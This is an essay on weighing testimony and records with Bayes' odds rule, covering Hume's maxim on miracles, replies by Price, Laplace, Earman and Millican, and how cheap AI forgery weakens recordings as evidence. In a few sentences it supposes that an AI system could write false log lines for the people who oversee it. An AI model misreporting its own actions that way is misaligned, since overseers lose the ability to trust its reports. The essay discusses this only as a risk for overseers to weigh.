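# How to judge evidence when forgery costs almost nothing, and what this means for people who oversee AI systems

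## What makes a report or a record evidence?

Most of what people believe about distant or past events rests on what others have said or on traces the events left behind. The theory of testimony, which philosophers and probability theorists have worked on since the eighteenth century, deals with how much such material should change a person's beliefs. Its best-known early problem was David Hume's question of whether any witness could make a miracle credible. Its central idea is that a statement or trace is evidence for an event only to the extent that it would be less likely to exist if the event had not happened. For a long time, films, voice recordings and financial accounts met this condition partly because they were hard to fake. Software can now produce convincing fakes at almost no cost, so the theory now matters in practice to courts, newsrooms and the people who check what AI systems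 have done.

### Reports, records and how they go wrong

A *report* is a statement by a person or a system that something happened. A *record* is an artefact that someone offers as a trace of an event, such as a video, a document or a log (a computer system's running list of its actions). The judge of such evidence is anyone who has to decide what to believe, such as a court judge, an editor or an auditor.

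False reports have two sources, which Richard Price, the minister and philosopher who answered Hume, listed as "the intention to deceive, and the danger of being deceived" (quoted in Millican, *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*). The philosopher Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, makes the same division in terms of sincerity and competence. Someone who testifies implies that she has both, and a person who keeps passing on falsehoods gets a reputation as either a liar or an idiot.

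Records can also fail in both ways. Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination is genuine, but according to a theory by the journalist Max Holland, which Rini recounts, it misled the official investigators without anyone lying. They assumed that it covered the whole shooting, when the first shot had come before Zapruder turned on his camera. A *forgery*, by contrast, is a record that someone has made to look like the trace of an event that did not happen. The difference matters when estimating how often each will occur. Nobody chooses where honest errors occur, and anyone who has watched a witness or an instrument for a while can form an idea of how frequent they are. But a forger chooses which event to fabricate, and picks one that is useful to somebody.

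Recordings have long served as a check on reports, a role Rini calls an "epistemic backstop". In 1974 Richard Nixon's aides were still telling the public that he had known nothing of the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 that recorded him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 a Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, since he only ever heard his own voice through his body. The public did not believe him, and he too resigned. Recordings also make people take more care over what they say when they know a camera may be running, and Rini thinks this less visible effect is the larger one.

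A recording is good evidence of an event only while it is hard to get unless the event happened. Fukuda's excuse was weak because in 2018 few people could imagine how else a reporter might have got such a tape.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for how much a piece of evidence should move a belief bears the name of Thomas Bayes, a British clergyman whose essay on it appeared in 1764, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out several equivalent versions, of which the handiest for testimony works with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. The rule is then a single multiplication:

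$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The *prior* is the probability that the judge gives the claim before considering the new report or record, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim, and it is itself a fraction:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{true-report rate}}{\text{false-report rate}}$$

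The *true-report rate* is the probability that a report or record would appear if the event happened. The *false-report rate* is the probability that it would appear if the event did not happen, through honest error or forgery. In medical testing, these are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The evidence raises the odds of the claim if the ratio of the true-report rate to the false-report rate is above 1, and lowers them if the ratio is below 1. At exactly 1, even vivid evidence doesn't change the odds, because it was equally likely to appear whether or not the event happened.

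Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. A record of it would appear with probability 0.9 if it happened, and an identical record would appear with probability 1 in 10,000 if it didn't. If such a record appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.0001, or 9,000. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 9,000 gives posterior odds of about 9 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

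Counting cases gives the same answer and may be easier to picture. Suppose the event could have happened on ten million occasions. It happens on 10,000 of them, and 9,000 of those leave a record. It does not happen on the other 9,990,000, but one in 10,000 of those produces a false record, which makes 999. Of the 9,999 records, about nine in ten are true and one in ten is false. A judge who holds one of them and knows nothing else about it can therefore raise the probability that the event happened from one in 1,000 to about nine in ten.

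The false-report rate usually affects the posterior more than the true-report rate does. If the recording equipment became perfect, raising the true-report rate from 0.9 to 1, the posterior would rise only from 90% to 91%. If the equipment missed more than half of all real events, lowering the true-report rate to 0.45, the posterior would still be 82%. But cutting the false-report rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would raise the posterior from 90% to 99.9%. The true-report rate can never exceed 1 and is seldom tiny for the kinds of record that people rely on, which limits how much it can change the ratio. False-report rates can differ by factors of thousands between one kind of record and another, and they can rise as easily as fall. Forgery can do so much damage because it raises the false-report rate.

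The true-report rate matters most when no record turns up. In the example, a missing record is about ten times as likely if the event did not happen as if it did (0.9999 against 0.1), so it cuts the probability of the event from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 10,000. A judge can infer something from a missing record only if events of that kind reliably leave one.

### The base-rate mistake

People new to this arithmetic often ignore the prior. They hear that a test is 95% accurate, see a positive result, and conclude that the patient is 95% likely to be ill. This is called the base-rate mistake, because it ignores the base rate, which is how common the condition is before anyone is tested for it.

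*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports how 553 American primary-care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training, answered a textbook question. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it detects every case but also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. The practitioners were asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. Their median answer was 95%. The right answer is about 2%, because in a group of 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive, but so do about 50 of the 999 who are well.

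The prior here is 1 in 1,000, as in the example of the record, so the two are easy to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a third example, a home test for Covid-19 that catches 94% of infections among people with symptoms and wrongly flags 2% of the uninfected.

| Evidence | True-report rate | False-report rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior, from a prior of 1 in 1,000 |
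|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the example | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Covid-19 home test | 0.94 | 0.02 | 47 | 4.5% |
| Test in the practitioners' question | 1.00 | 0.05 | 20 | 2% |

Ranking the evidence from highest to lowest true-report rate puts the weakest support first and by far the strongest last. Even a false-positive rate of 5% is fifty times the rate of the disease.

People who do use a prior can still start from the wrong one. Morgan and colleagues also described ordinary patients, such as a 65-year-old man with a positive urine culture and no pain or difficulty in urinating. The practitioners' answers implied a median likelihood ratio of 9, which is what the medical literature supports. They had read the test correctly, but they had started from a median prior of 20% when the true figure was at most 1%, and they ended at 80% when it was no higher than about 8%. A judge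 of records can make the same mistake by weighing a video sensibly but starting from a poor estimate of how often such things happen.

Experienced people have this problem too. In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026) gave eight written scenarios to 142 surgeons, most of whom had over 15 years in practice. In the scenario that paired a low prior probability with a positive scan, only 11% weighed the two correctly. The surgeons did better in other scenarios, and 85% chose the fully Bayesian answer at least once, so whether they use the skill seems to depend on the setting.

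### Where the false-report rate comes from

Medical tests have measured error rates because researchers can try them on people whose condition they already know. Nobody has measured such rates for videos or ledgers, but rough estimates can still be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of continental drift. Geologists couldn't put a number on how likely the matching coastlines, rock strata and fossils of Africa and South America would be if the continents had never moved, but they could agree that these matches were vastly more likely if the continents had moved.

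Such agreement depends on background beliefs about how the evidence is produced. People used to believe that almost nobody could make a video of an event that hadn't happened, or would pay to do so. Viewers seldom put this belief into words, but it led them to assume a low false-report rate for video. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound and video on request) has undermined that belief.

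Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, calls the change a "cost collapse". Work that once took a video editor, a graphic designer or a voice actor now takes a typed prompt or a ready-made service, and each further fake costs almost nothing. He argues that institutions had built their procedures around proofs that were informative because they were expensive to fabricate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of the tools as free or cheap, and says they can be used anonymously and without technical skill. According to an article in Fortune (2025), a few seconds of someone's speech are now enough to clone their voice convincingly, and fake faces no longer show the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw that used to give them away. Logs are even easier to fake. They are mostly plain text in a regular format, with no face or voice to get right, so a system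 that can write a persuasive letter can also write a log.

The false-report rate depends on both how often somebody makes a fake and how often the fake passes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two studies of how often fakes pass. In one, people took text from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In the other, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. For how often somebody makes a fake, it finds no comprehensive statistics, only databases of incidents and a good deal of under-reporting. The false-report rate may have risen a great deal for valuable claims but hardly at all for dull ones that nobody would profit from faking. Ferrara recounts a case from early 2024 in which an employee in Hong Kong authorised large transfers after joining what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues.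 Fraudsters had fabricated the other participants from public footage. A few years earlier, seeing and hearing several colleagues at once would have been about the best evidence available in an office.

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argued in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that videos will carry less information once fakes are cheap and easy to make. In terms of the odds rule, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1, and the posterior depends more on the prior. Weaker evidence therefore does less to bring people with different priors into agreement. Two people who begin at 1% and 50% both end at about 99% or higher after seeing a record with a ratio of 9,000. After evidence with the Covid test's ratio of 47, they end at 32% and 98%.

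If almost anyone could have made a record, it follows from the arithmetic that a judge should fall back on prior belief. But a judge who dismisses every unwelcome record as a probable fake may never learn that the prior was wrong, and it is not obvious how records could regain their value. The problem is acute for the *overseer*, the person responsible for checking what an AI system has done, because much of the overseer's evidence is text that the system wrote, and the system can write a false log line as easily as a true one.

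## When should one report of an improbable event be believed?

The simplest case has one witness, one report and an event that hardly ever happens. Hume proposed a rule for it in "Of Miracles", part of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). The rule is wrong, and other people's work on lotteries and coloured balls showed where. The corrected rule is more useful for judging records.

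### Hume's maxim

Hume thought that people trust witnesses because they have learned from experience that what witnesses say usually matches the facts. How far to trust a particular report therefore depends on features that experience has linked with truth or falsehood, such as the number of witnesses, their character, their manner, and whether anyone contradicts them. It also depends on the event reported. Evidence for an unusual event, he wrote, "admits of a diminution, greater or less", according to how unusual the event is. He cited a Roman proverb about stories too unlikely to believe even from Cato, a politician known for his honesty, and he sided with an Indian prince who at first refused to believe in frost.

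Hume treated miracles as the extreme case, because all human experience counts against them and testimony would have to outweigh that experience. He concluded that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it is "of such a kind, that its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. If someone told him they had seen a dead man come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that this person was lying or mistaken, or that it had really happened, and he would "always reject the greater miracle", meaning the less probable of the two.

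Hume gave no formula, but it is easy to supply one, as Millican does in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*. He takes Hume to assume that each kind of testimony has its own typical error rate, whatever event it concerns, and he calls this the Independence Assumption. Let $e$ be the error rate and $m$ the prior probability of the event. A true report of the event requires that the event happens and the witness gets it right, which has probability $m(1-e)$. A false report requires that the event does not happen and the witness gets it wrong, which has probability $(1-m)e$. The report is more likely to be true than false if

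$$m(1-e) > (1-m)e, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad m > e.$$

Hume's maxim, stated in terms of probability, is that one report of an improbable event deserves belief only if the event is more probable than a mistake by that kind of witness.

Hume's maxim is exactly right for some evidence. Millican imagines that a man called Fred takes a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test gives the wrong answer to one person in a thousand, whether or not they have the condition, and Fred tests positive. A mistaken test is a thousand times as probable as the condition, so by the maxim Fred should not believe the result. Counting the cases leads to the same conclusion. If a billion people took the test, 999 would correctly test positive and 999,999 would wrongly test positive, so Fred's chance of having the condition is 1 in 1,002. The result would become believable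 if the condition affected more than one person in a thousand, which is also the threshold the maxim gives. Millican credits Hume with anticipating the base-rate mistake more than two centuries before the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it.

### Price's reply

Richard Price, who arranged the publication of Bayes' essay, answered Hume in his *Four Dissertations* of 1767. He pointed out that people routinely believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony, and are right to. The odds against any particular lottery result are enormous before the draw, yet people don't ask for special proof when a newspaper prints the winning number.

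Most everyday news is improbable if the report is detailed enough. Millican's example is a BBC radio announcement about the 1967 Grand National, a British horse race. Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider ridden by John Buckingham, won after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Suppose, ungenerously, that one such announcement in 20 contains a mistake. A mistake is then far more probable than a win by that horse, with that jockey, after that accident at that fence, so by Hume's maxim listeners should not have believed the announcement.

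Price also imagined a newspaper that prints uncommon news and gets it right two times in three. It carries nine stories of events such as a person reaching the age of a hundred, a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. Each of these events is rarer than an error by the newspaper, so a reader who follows Hume rejects all nine stories, including the six that are true.

Price's explanation was that the improbability of an event does not in itself "lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". A person can see an unlikely event as clearly as a likely one. He held that if a witness has no motive to deceive, and her senses mislead her one time in ten, her report gives any event a probability of nine in ten, however improbable it was before she spoke.

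"Wrong one time in ten" can mean that the witness misreports one in ten of the things she sees, or that one in ten of her reports of a particular event is false. Millican observes that Price starts with the first rate and ends with the second, as if they were the same. Price's newspaper argument works only because it starts from the share of uncommon stories that prove true, which is what a reader would want to find out.

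One of Price's examples shows how far apart the two figures can be. Someone draws a ball at random from a heap of 100 black and white balls, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that it is black. Price was right about lotteries, but he was wrong to apply the same reasoning here and give the report odds of nine to one whether the heap held 33 black balls, ten or only one. In 1,000 draws from the heap with one black ball, putting the ball back each time, about ten balls are black, and the witness correctly reports nine of them. The other 990 are white, and she mistakes 99 of those for black. Only nine of her 108 reports of "black" are true, or one in 12. With ten black balls in the heap, a report of "black" is as likely to be false as true, and with 33 it is true about 82% of the time.

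### Laplace's lottery and urn

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through both kinds of case in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). The philosopher of science John Earman reconstructs them with Bayes' rule in *Hume's Abject Failure*. In both cases, the witness misreports what she sees one time in ten.

In the lottery there are 1,000 tickets with one winner, and the witness announces that number 79 has won. The prior is 1 in 1,000 and the true-report rate is 0.9. To find the false-report rate, suppose that some other number won. The witness then makes a mistake with probability 0.1, and there are 999 wrong numbers she could name. If she has no leaning towards any of them, the chance that her mistake lands on 79 is 1 in 999. The false-report rate is therefore 0.1 divided by 999, or about 1 in 10,000. The odds rule gives

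$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1/999} = 9.$$

Odds of nine to one correspond to a probability of 0.9, as Price said. The 999 cancels out, so the answer would be the same with ten tickets or a million. Extra tickets lower the odds that number 79 won, but they lower the chance that a careless witness would happen to say "79" by the same factor.

In the other case an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one. Somebody draws a ball and the witness says that it is white. The prior is again 1 in 1,000 and the true-report rate is again 0.9. But if the ball was black and the witness made a mistake, "white" was the only wrong answer available. The false-report rate is the whole 0.1, and the odds rule gives

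$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = \frac{1}{111}.$$

The probability that the ball was white is 1 in 112. With a million balls, it would be about 1 in 111,000.

In 10,000 lottery drawings, number 79 wins ten times, and the witness correctly announces it nine times. She makes 999 mistakes in the other 9,990 drawings, but these are scattered over all the wrong numbers, so only about one of them is a false report of 79. She therefore announces 79 ten times and is right nine times. In 10,000 drawings from the urn, the white ball also comes up ten times, and she correctly reports it nine times. She again makes 999 mistakes in the other 9,990 drawings, but every one of them is a false report of white, so only nine of her 1,008 reports of white are correct. This is why her report of 79 is credible and her report of white is not, even though she is equally careless in both cases.

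Laplace himself concluded more broadly that the more extraordinary any event is, the more likely it is that the witness is wrong. His own lottery is a counterexample. As Earman says, Hume's "diminution" occurs only in some cases.

### How likely is this particular false report?

A judge therefore needs to know how often the witness, or witnesses like her, would make this particular report when it was false, not just her overall error rate.

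That depends on what else the witness might have said. Suppose, as Millican suggests, that she wrongly believes every ball in the urn is a different colour. When she misjudges a black ball, she might call it green or yellow instead of white, and the more balls there are, the more wrong colours she has to choose from. False reports of "white" therefore become rarer as balls are added, and the case becomes more like the lottery.

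Earman applies the comparison to a report that a man walked unaided across a lake. The case is like the urn if the only alternative is an empty lake, because every way for the lake to be empty looks the same to the witness. It is more like the lottery if the alternatives look different from one another, for example if one is a man hanging from a balloon by invisible wires. Because the answer depends on such details, Earman thinks no general rule can determine whether reports of miracles suffer from the diminution.

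He also separates two claims that Hume's proverb about Cato conflates. The first is that for any witness who sometimes errs or lies, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. This is true. For example, if a witness sometimes mistakes black balls for white ones, adding enough black balls will make a report of "white" too improbable to believe. The second claim, that some stories are too improbable to believe from any possible witness, does not follow, because a low enough false-report rate will overcome any prior above zero. With one white ball in 1,000, a report of "white" becomes more likely true than false once the witness mistakes black for white less often than about once in 1,000 draws.

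Error rates can also differ between one report and its opposite. Millican gives the example of someone looking out over a foggy Scottish loch at twilight. We have no reason to think he would mistake a floating log for a sea monster exactly as often as the reverse. Similarly, a medical test may be so sensitive that it seldom misses a disease but often detects one that is not there. In both cases, a judge could not work out from a single error rate how much to trust a particular report.

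Price noticed something similar about lotteries. People would believe at once that number 1500 was drawn first, but they would hesitate if they heard it was number 1, though the two results are equally probable. Price thought people are more tempted to make up a striking result because it is more fun to tell. He presented this as an exception to his rule, but it follows from the odds rule, since a false report of number 1 is more likely than a false report of number 1500.

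### Is the maxim trivial?

Earman's main charge against Hume is that Hume's thesis is either a platitude or plainly false. *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (Earman 1993) and Earman's book both go through several ways of translating Hume's maxim into probabilities. Everyone agrees that Hume was comparing two improbabilities, but he did not say exactly which. Price took one to be the prior of the event, and seems to have taken the other to be the chance that the report is false, given that the witness has made it. Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing machines, considered several readings in 1838, including one that compares the prior with the false-report rate. The modern philosophers Gillies and Sobel compare the prior with the chance, before anyone has spoken, that the event will not happen and the witness will report it anyway.

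| Whose reading | The event can become more probable than not only if... | How the condition fares |
|---|---|---|
| Price | its prior exceeds the probability that the report is false, given that it was made | Wrong: a report may fail this and still deserve odds of ten to one |
| Babbage | its prior exceeds the false-report rate | Very nearly necessary for improbable events, but not sufficient |
| Gillies and Sobel | its prior exceeds the probability of "no event, but a report of it" | Necessary, but not sufficient |
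| Earman | it is more probable than not, given the report | Necessary and sufficient, but says nothing |
| Millican | its prior exceeds the typical error rate of that kind of testimony | Right for yes-or-no tests, wrong for lotteries |

Earman prefers the reading that makes the maxim always correct. He argues that both probabilities should take the report into account, because the witness has already spoken. On this reading, Hume advises only that a report makes a miracle credible when it makes the miracle more probable than not. George Campbell, who published a reply to Hume in 1762, had already called the maxim "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant" ever announced so solemnly. Defenders of Hume sometimes say that he at least taught people to demand extraordinary proof for extraordinary claims. Earman replies that this demand was common ground in the eighteenth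 century, even among Hume's religious opponents, who thought they had met it.

He also objects to the end of Hume's maxim, which says that even when the testimony outweighs the experience against the event, we should subtract the strength of that experience and believe only as firmly as the remainder allows. If the probability of the event already reflects both, subtracting again counts the same evidence twice.

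One version of Hume's thesis, that no testimony could ever make a miracle probable, is plainly false. Hume wrote something very close to it in the early editions of the essay, but in 1768 he changed the wording to say only that no testimony had ever done so. Earman wonders whether Price's criticism prompted the change, but finds the evidence unclear. Earman also takes Hume to have given any breach of a well-established law of nature a probability of exactly zero, which no amount of evidence could raise. Millican rejects this, citing a 1761 letter in which Hume said that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker. Hume could not have written that if he had thought the evidence for a law of nature could never be outweighed.

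Millican also has the better argument about triviality. Hume wrote of testimony "of such a kind", and of its strength "considered apart and in itself". He was therefore comparing the general reliability of a type of witness with the general rarity of a type of event, and a judge can know both before hearing the report. Fred's case shows that this comparison is informative. If he asks whether tests of this kind go wrong more often than people have the condition, he learns something that most patients would miss. On Earman's reading, he would only be repeating the question he started with, which is whether he probably has the condition now that he has tested positive.

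But a maxim with some content can be mistaken, and this one is.

### Millican's revised maxim

In his fullest verdict, published in December 2025, Millican concludes that Hume was right that base rates matter but overlooked the many ways a report can be false.

He demonstrates the mistake with a daily prize draw that has four possible outcomes. Outcome A is by far the most common, B is 100 times rarer than A, C is 100 times rarer than B, and D is 100 times rarer than C. A newspaper reports the outcome correctly 97% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong answers. Its reports of A are almost always true, while 49% of its reports of B, about 1% of its reports of C and fewer than one in 10,000 of its reports of D are true. As Hume expected, reports of rarer outcomes are less credible. But Hume's maxim implies that B needs a prior probability of 3%, the newspaper's error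 rate, for a report of it to be 50% likely to be true. A prior of about 1% is enough, because the errors are split among three wrong answers and only a third of the false reports made when A occurs are reports of B.

The maxim does much worse when there are more possible errors. In another of Millican's examples, a newspaper clerk takes down the winning number of a 1,000-ticket lottery over the telephone and gets it wrong 1% of the time. Someone who holds ticket 718 and sees that number in the paper should be 99% sure of having won. Hume's maxim, which is off by a factor of 999 in this case, implies that the ticket-holder should not believe the report, because a 1% chance of error is greater than a 0.1% chance of winning.

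One might try to repair it by dividing the error rate by the number of possible errors. Millican thinks this would seldom work outside games of chance, because the possible false reports are usually too many to list and some are far more likely than others. He starts instead from the particular event, M. His revised maxim is that testimony cannot make an initially improbable event more probable than not unless a false report of M, supposing M did not happen, "would be even less probable than M itself". In other words, the false-report rate for M must be lower than M's prior probability.

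| Case | Prior | Overall error rate | False-report rate for this event | Hume's maxim | Revised maxim | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred's genetic test | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Fails | Fails | 0.1% |
| White ball from the urn | 0.1% | 10% | 10% | Fails | Fails | 0.9% |
| Outcome B in the prize draw | 0.99% | 3% | 1% | Fails | Just fails | 49% |
| Number 79 in the lottery | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | Fails | Passes | 90% |
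| Ticket 718 in the newspaper | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% | Fails | Passes | 99% |

A judge who followed Hume's maxim would reject all five reports. A judge using the revised maxim would correctly separate the two lottery reports from the other three, and would correctly classify even outcome B, which falls just short of the halfway mark.

Earman's 1993 article contains a formula that allows a stricter test. If $m$ is the prior, $p$ the true-report rate and $q$ the false-report rate, a report makes the event more probable than not exactly when

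$$m > q \times \frac{1-m}{p}.$$

The revised maxim is this condition without the fraction, so it is reliable when the fraction is close to 1. For an improbable event, the top of the fraction is always close to 1, but the bottom need not be. Suppose an event has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and a witness falsely reports it on one in 2,000 of the occasions when it does not happen. That is below the prior, so the report passes. But if the witness reports the event only one time in ten when it does happen, the probability that the report is true is only about 17%. Passing the test is therefore not enough to justify belief, and Millican does not say that it is. A judge must also ask whether the witness would have been likely to make the report if the event had happened.

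The maxim can also be slightly too strict. Millican's proof of it assumes that the event is less probable than the witness's failing to report it if it happened, which may not hold for quite probable events. If an event has a prior of 40%, a true-report rate of 0.9 and a false-report rate of 0.5, a report raises its probability to about 55%, even though the false-report rate is higher than the prior. For an event with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the assumption can fail only if the witness almost never misses it. Even if the witness never missed it, a report would make the event more probable than not only if the false-report rate were below about 0.1001%, compared with the maxim's limit of 0.1%. Nobody could estimate the rate precisely enough for that difference to matter.

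The revised maxim is the comparison that Earman found in Babbage and set aside in 1993 as neither necessary nor sufficient. In his book he allowed that it comes close to being necessary, and he used it to restate Hume's case against religious miracles. If a miracle has a prior probability of one in a hundred million, and devout witnesses would be nearly certain to report it if they saw it, their testimony can make it credible only if the chance of a false report is below about one in a hundred million. Earman calls this a platitude in a useful quantitative form, and Millican calls the revised maxim correct but no "magic bullet". Earman and Millican agree about the mathematics but differ about how much credit Hume deserves.

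### Where the two numbers come from

To apply the revised maxim, a judge needs a prior and a false-report rate, and people can disagree about both.

For miracles, the prior is the harder of the two. Hume treated a miracle as the most improbable kind of event and based its improbability on past experience. Millican objects that a Christian can accept all of that experience, agree that the dead stay dead in the ordinary course of nature, and still believe that God once made an exception. Counting ordinary deaths can't settle whether there was an exception. Millican himself rejects reports of miracles because of their record. People have reported a great many miracles in support of many incompatible religions, and none has clearly survived careful investigation where that was possible.

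A false-report rate depends on which witnesses the judge counts as similar. Earman notes that religious enthusiasts as a group may often have believed in miracles that did not happen. But a particular set of witnesses might think that faith should not rest on miracles, and might work to keep false ones out of the record. Their rate could be much lower than the group's, and Hume's brief survey of famous miracles did not include enough detail to tell.

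In the second half of his essay, Hume asked why some false reports are common. He blamed people's love of wonder and the pleasure of being first with a story, and gave gossip about marriage as an everyday example. In country towns, he wrote, if two young people of equal rank met twice, the whole neighbourhood said they would marry. A marriage is not an improbable event, and the neighbours may have been truthful about everything else, but sensible people still waited for better evidence because they knew how often people told that particular story when it was false.

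## How much is a record worth when anyone can fake it?

The witness in Laplace's lottery was careless, but she had no reason to prefer one wrong number to another. In the chapter that Earman reprints, Laplace also considered a witness who has a large stake on number 79 and would gain credit if people thought it had won. She still gives a false report one time in ten, but Laplace supposed that one in nine of her false reports would name 79, rather than being spread evenly over the losing numbers. Her announcement of 79 is then true with probability 9/120, or 7.5%, compared with 90% when she has no stake.

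A stake might also make her more likely to announce 79 when it really wins. Laplace allowed for this and found that it barely raises the probability that her announcement is true. Even if she always announced a real win, that probability would be only 10/121, or about 8%.

In the extreme case, every false report names 79. Her announcement is then true only one time in 112, the same as for the white ball in the urn, because in both cases a false report can take only one form.

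Even a much smaller bias would greatly weaken the announcement. If one in 100 of her false reports named 79, the announcement would be slightly more likely to be false than true. A suspicion that she has a stake can also be enough to weaken it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that she has bet on 79 and would name it in every false report, and that otherwise she has no preference. The probability that 79 won is then about 8%.

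Laplace used this reasoning to criticize a version of Pascal's wager in which witnesses promise an endless series of happy lives to anyone who obeys a certain rule. The wager holds that the prize is large enough to justify obeying even if the witnesses are probably wrong. Laplace compared them to someone who announces that the highest number in an urn has been drawn, and who has a strong interest in saying so. If one report in ten is false and half of the false ones name the highest number, the announcement has about one chance in 51 of being true with 1,000 numbers in the urn, and one in 50,001 with a million. Making the prize a thousand times larger therefore makes the promise about a thousand times less credible, so increasing it further gains the witnesses almost nothing.

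### Motive, forging and passing

A forger is like the witness with a stake, because he chooses what to fabricate for its usefulness. To see what cheap forgery changes, it helps to break the false-report rate into three probabilities:

$$\text{false-report rate} = \text{motive} \times \text{forging} \times \text{passing}$$

*Motive* is the probability that, if the claim is false, somebody wants people to believe it. *Forging* is the probability that such a person makes a forgery. *Passing* is the probability that the forgery survives the judge's inspection. The numbers in this illustration are invented, since nobody has measured these probabilities for videos or documents. The illustration also leaves out honest error, which adds to the false-report rate.

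In the earlier example, an event had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and left a record 9 times in 10 when it happened. The false-report rate was 1 in 10,000. That rate could arise if somebody wanted to fake the event on 1 occasion in 100, 1 in 20 of those people went ahead, and 1 in 5 forgeries passed as genuine. The table shows what happens when these figures change.

| Situation | Motive | Forging | Passing | False-report rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
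|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery is costly and often detected | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Costly but undetectable | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1,800 | 64% |
| Free but often detected | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 | 450 | 31% |
| Free and undetectable | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 90 | 8% |
| Free and undetectable, dull claim | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 90,000 | 99% |
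| Free and undetectable, bitterly contested claim | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1.8 | 0.2% |

When forgery becomes free and undetectable, the probability that a recorded event happened drops from 90% to about 8%, even though real events leave records as reliably as before. Ten million occasions still produce 9,000 true records, but the number of false ones rises from 999 to 99,900.

Whether the chance of forging or the chance of passing matters more depends on how much further each can rise. The chance of passing is already high for some kinds of record. If 80% of cloned voices fool listeners, as in the study mentioned earlier, perfect clones would raise the false-report rate by only a quarter. The chance of forging may have much more room to rise, because most people who would have liked to fake something lacked the skill, money or time.

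Once forging and passing have both reached 1, only motive is left:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{true-report rate}}{\text{motive}} \leq \frac{1}{\text{motive}}$$

The true-report rate cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance that somebody wants to fake the record. If that chance is 1 in 100, no record of the event can multiply its odds by more than 100, however sharp the picture is. Under Millican's revised maxim, a record that anyone could have faked is therefore not enough for an improbable event unless the event happens more often than somebody would want to fake it.

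This ceiling is the worst case for a judge worried about forgers. In practice, some people with a motive to forge hold back because of conscience or fear of punishment, so the probability of forging stays below 1 even when the software is free.

Incidental detail doesn't raise the limit on how strong a record can be as evidence. A video of a minister taking a bribe might show a blue tie, a clock at ten past three and a half-eaten sandwich. That exact combination is very improbable, but a forged video would have to show some particular combination of details too. As with the extra tickets in the lottery, the details make a true record and a false one less probable by about the same factor. They help only if the judge can check them against something the forger could not have known.

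Rini gives an example where the ceiling is close to 1. She imagines a recording, released late in the 2020 American presidential campaign, in which Donald Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence. She says she would seriously doubt the tape, despite having strong prior reasons to suspect him, because many people at home and abroad would want to make one "regardless of its underlying truth".

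If a forger would act whether or not the event happened, some true claims will come with forged evidence, and the true-report rate has to include those records. Suppose secret collusion leaves a genuine tape one time in ten, and someone forges one half the time, whether or not there was collusion. A tape then appears with probability 0.55 if there was collusion and 0.5 if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a voter who thought collusion was 60% likely should now think it 62% likely. Proving that the tape was forged would not clear the candidate, because the voter's estimate would only return to roughly 60%.

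### Which records keep their value?

If motive limits how often people forge records, the records that nobody would bother to fake should lose the least value as evidence. A shop receipt for a pint of milk is easy to forge, but hardly anyone has a reason to do it. When such a receipt is wrong, the cause is still usually an honest mistake.

A receipt is usually too dull for anyone to bother faking, but that changes if the customer later needs an alibi. If a judge knows the receipt existed before the crime, it is still good evidence. One that turns up afterwards in the suspect's email is worth little, because someone could have made or altered it once it became useful. So a record's dullness is a reason to trust it only if we also know something about when it was made.

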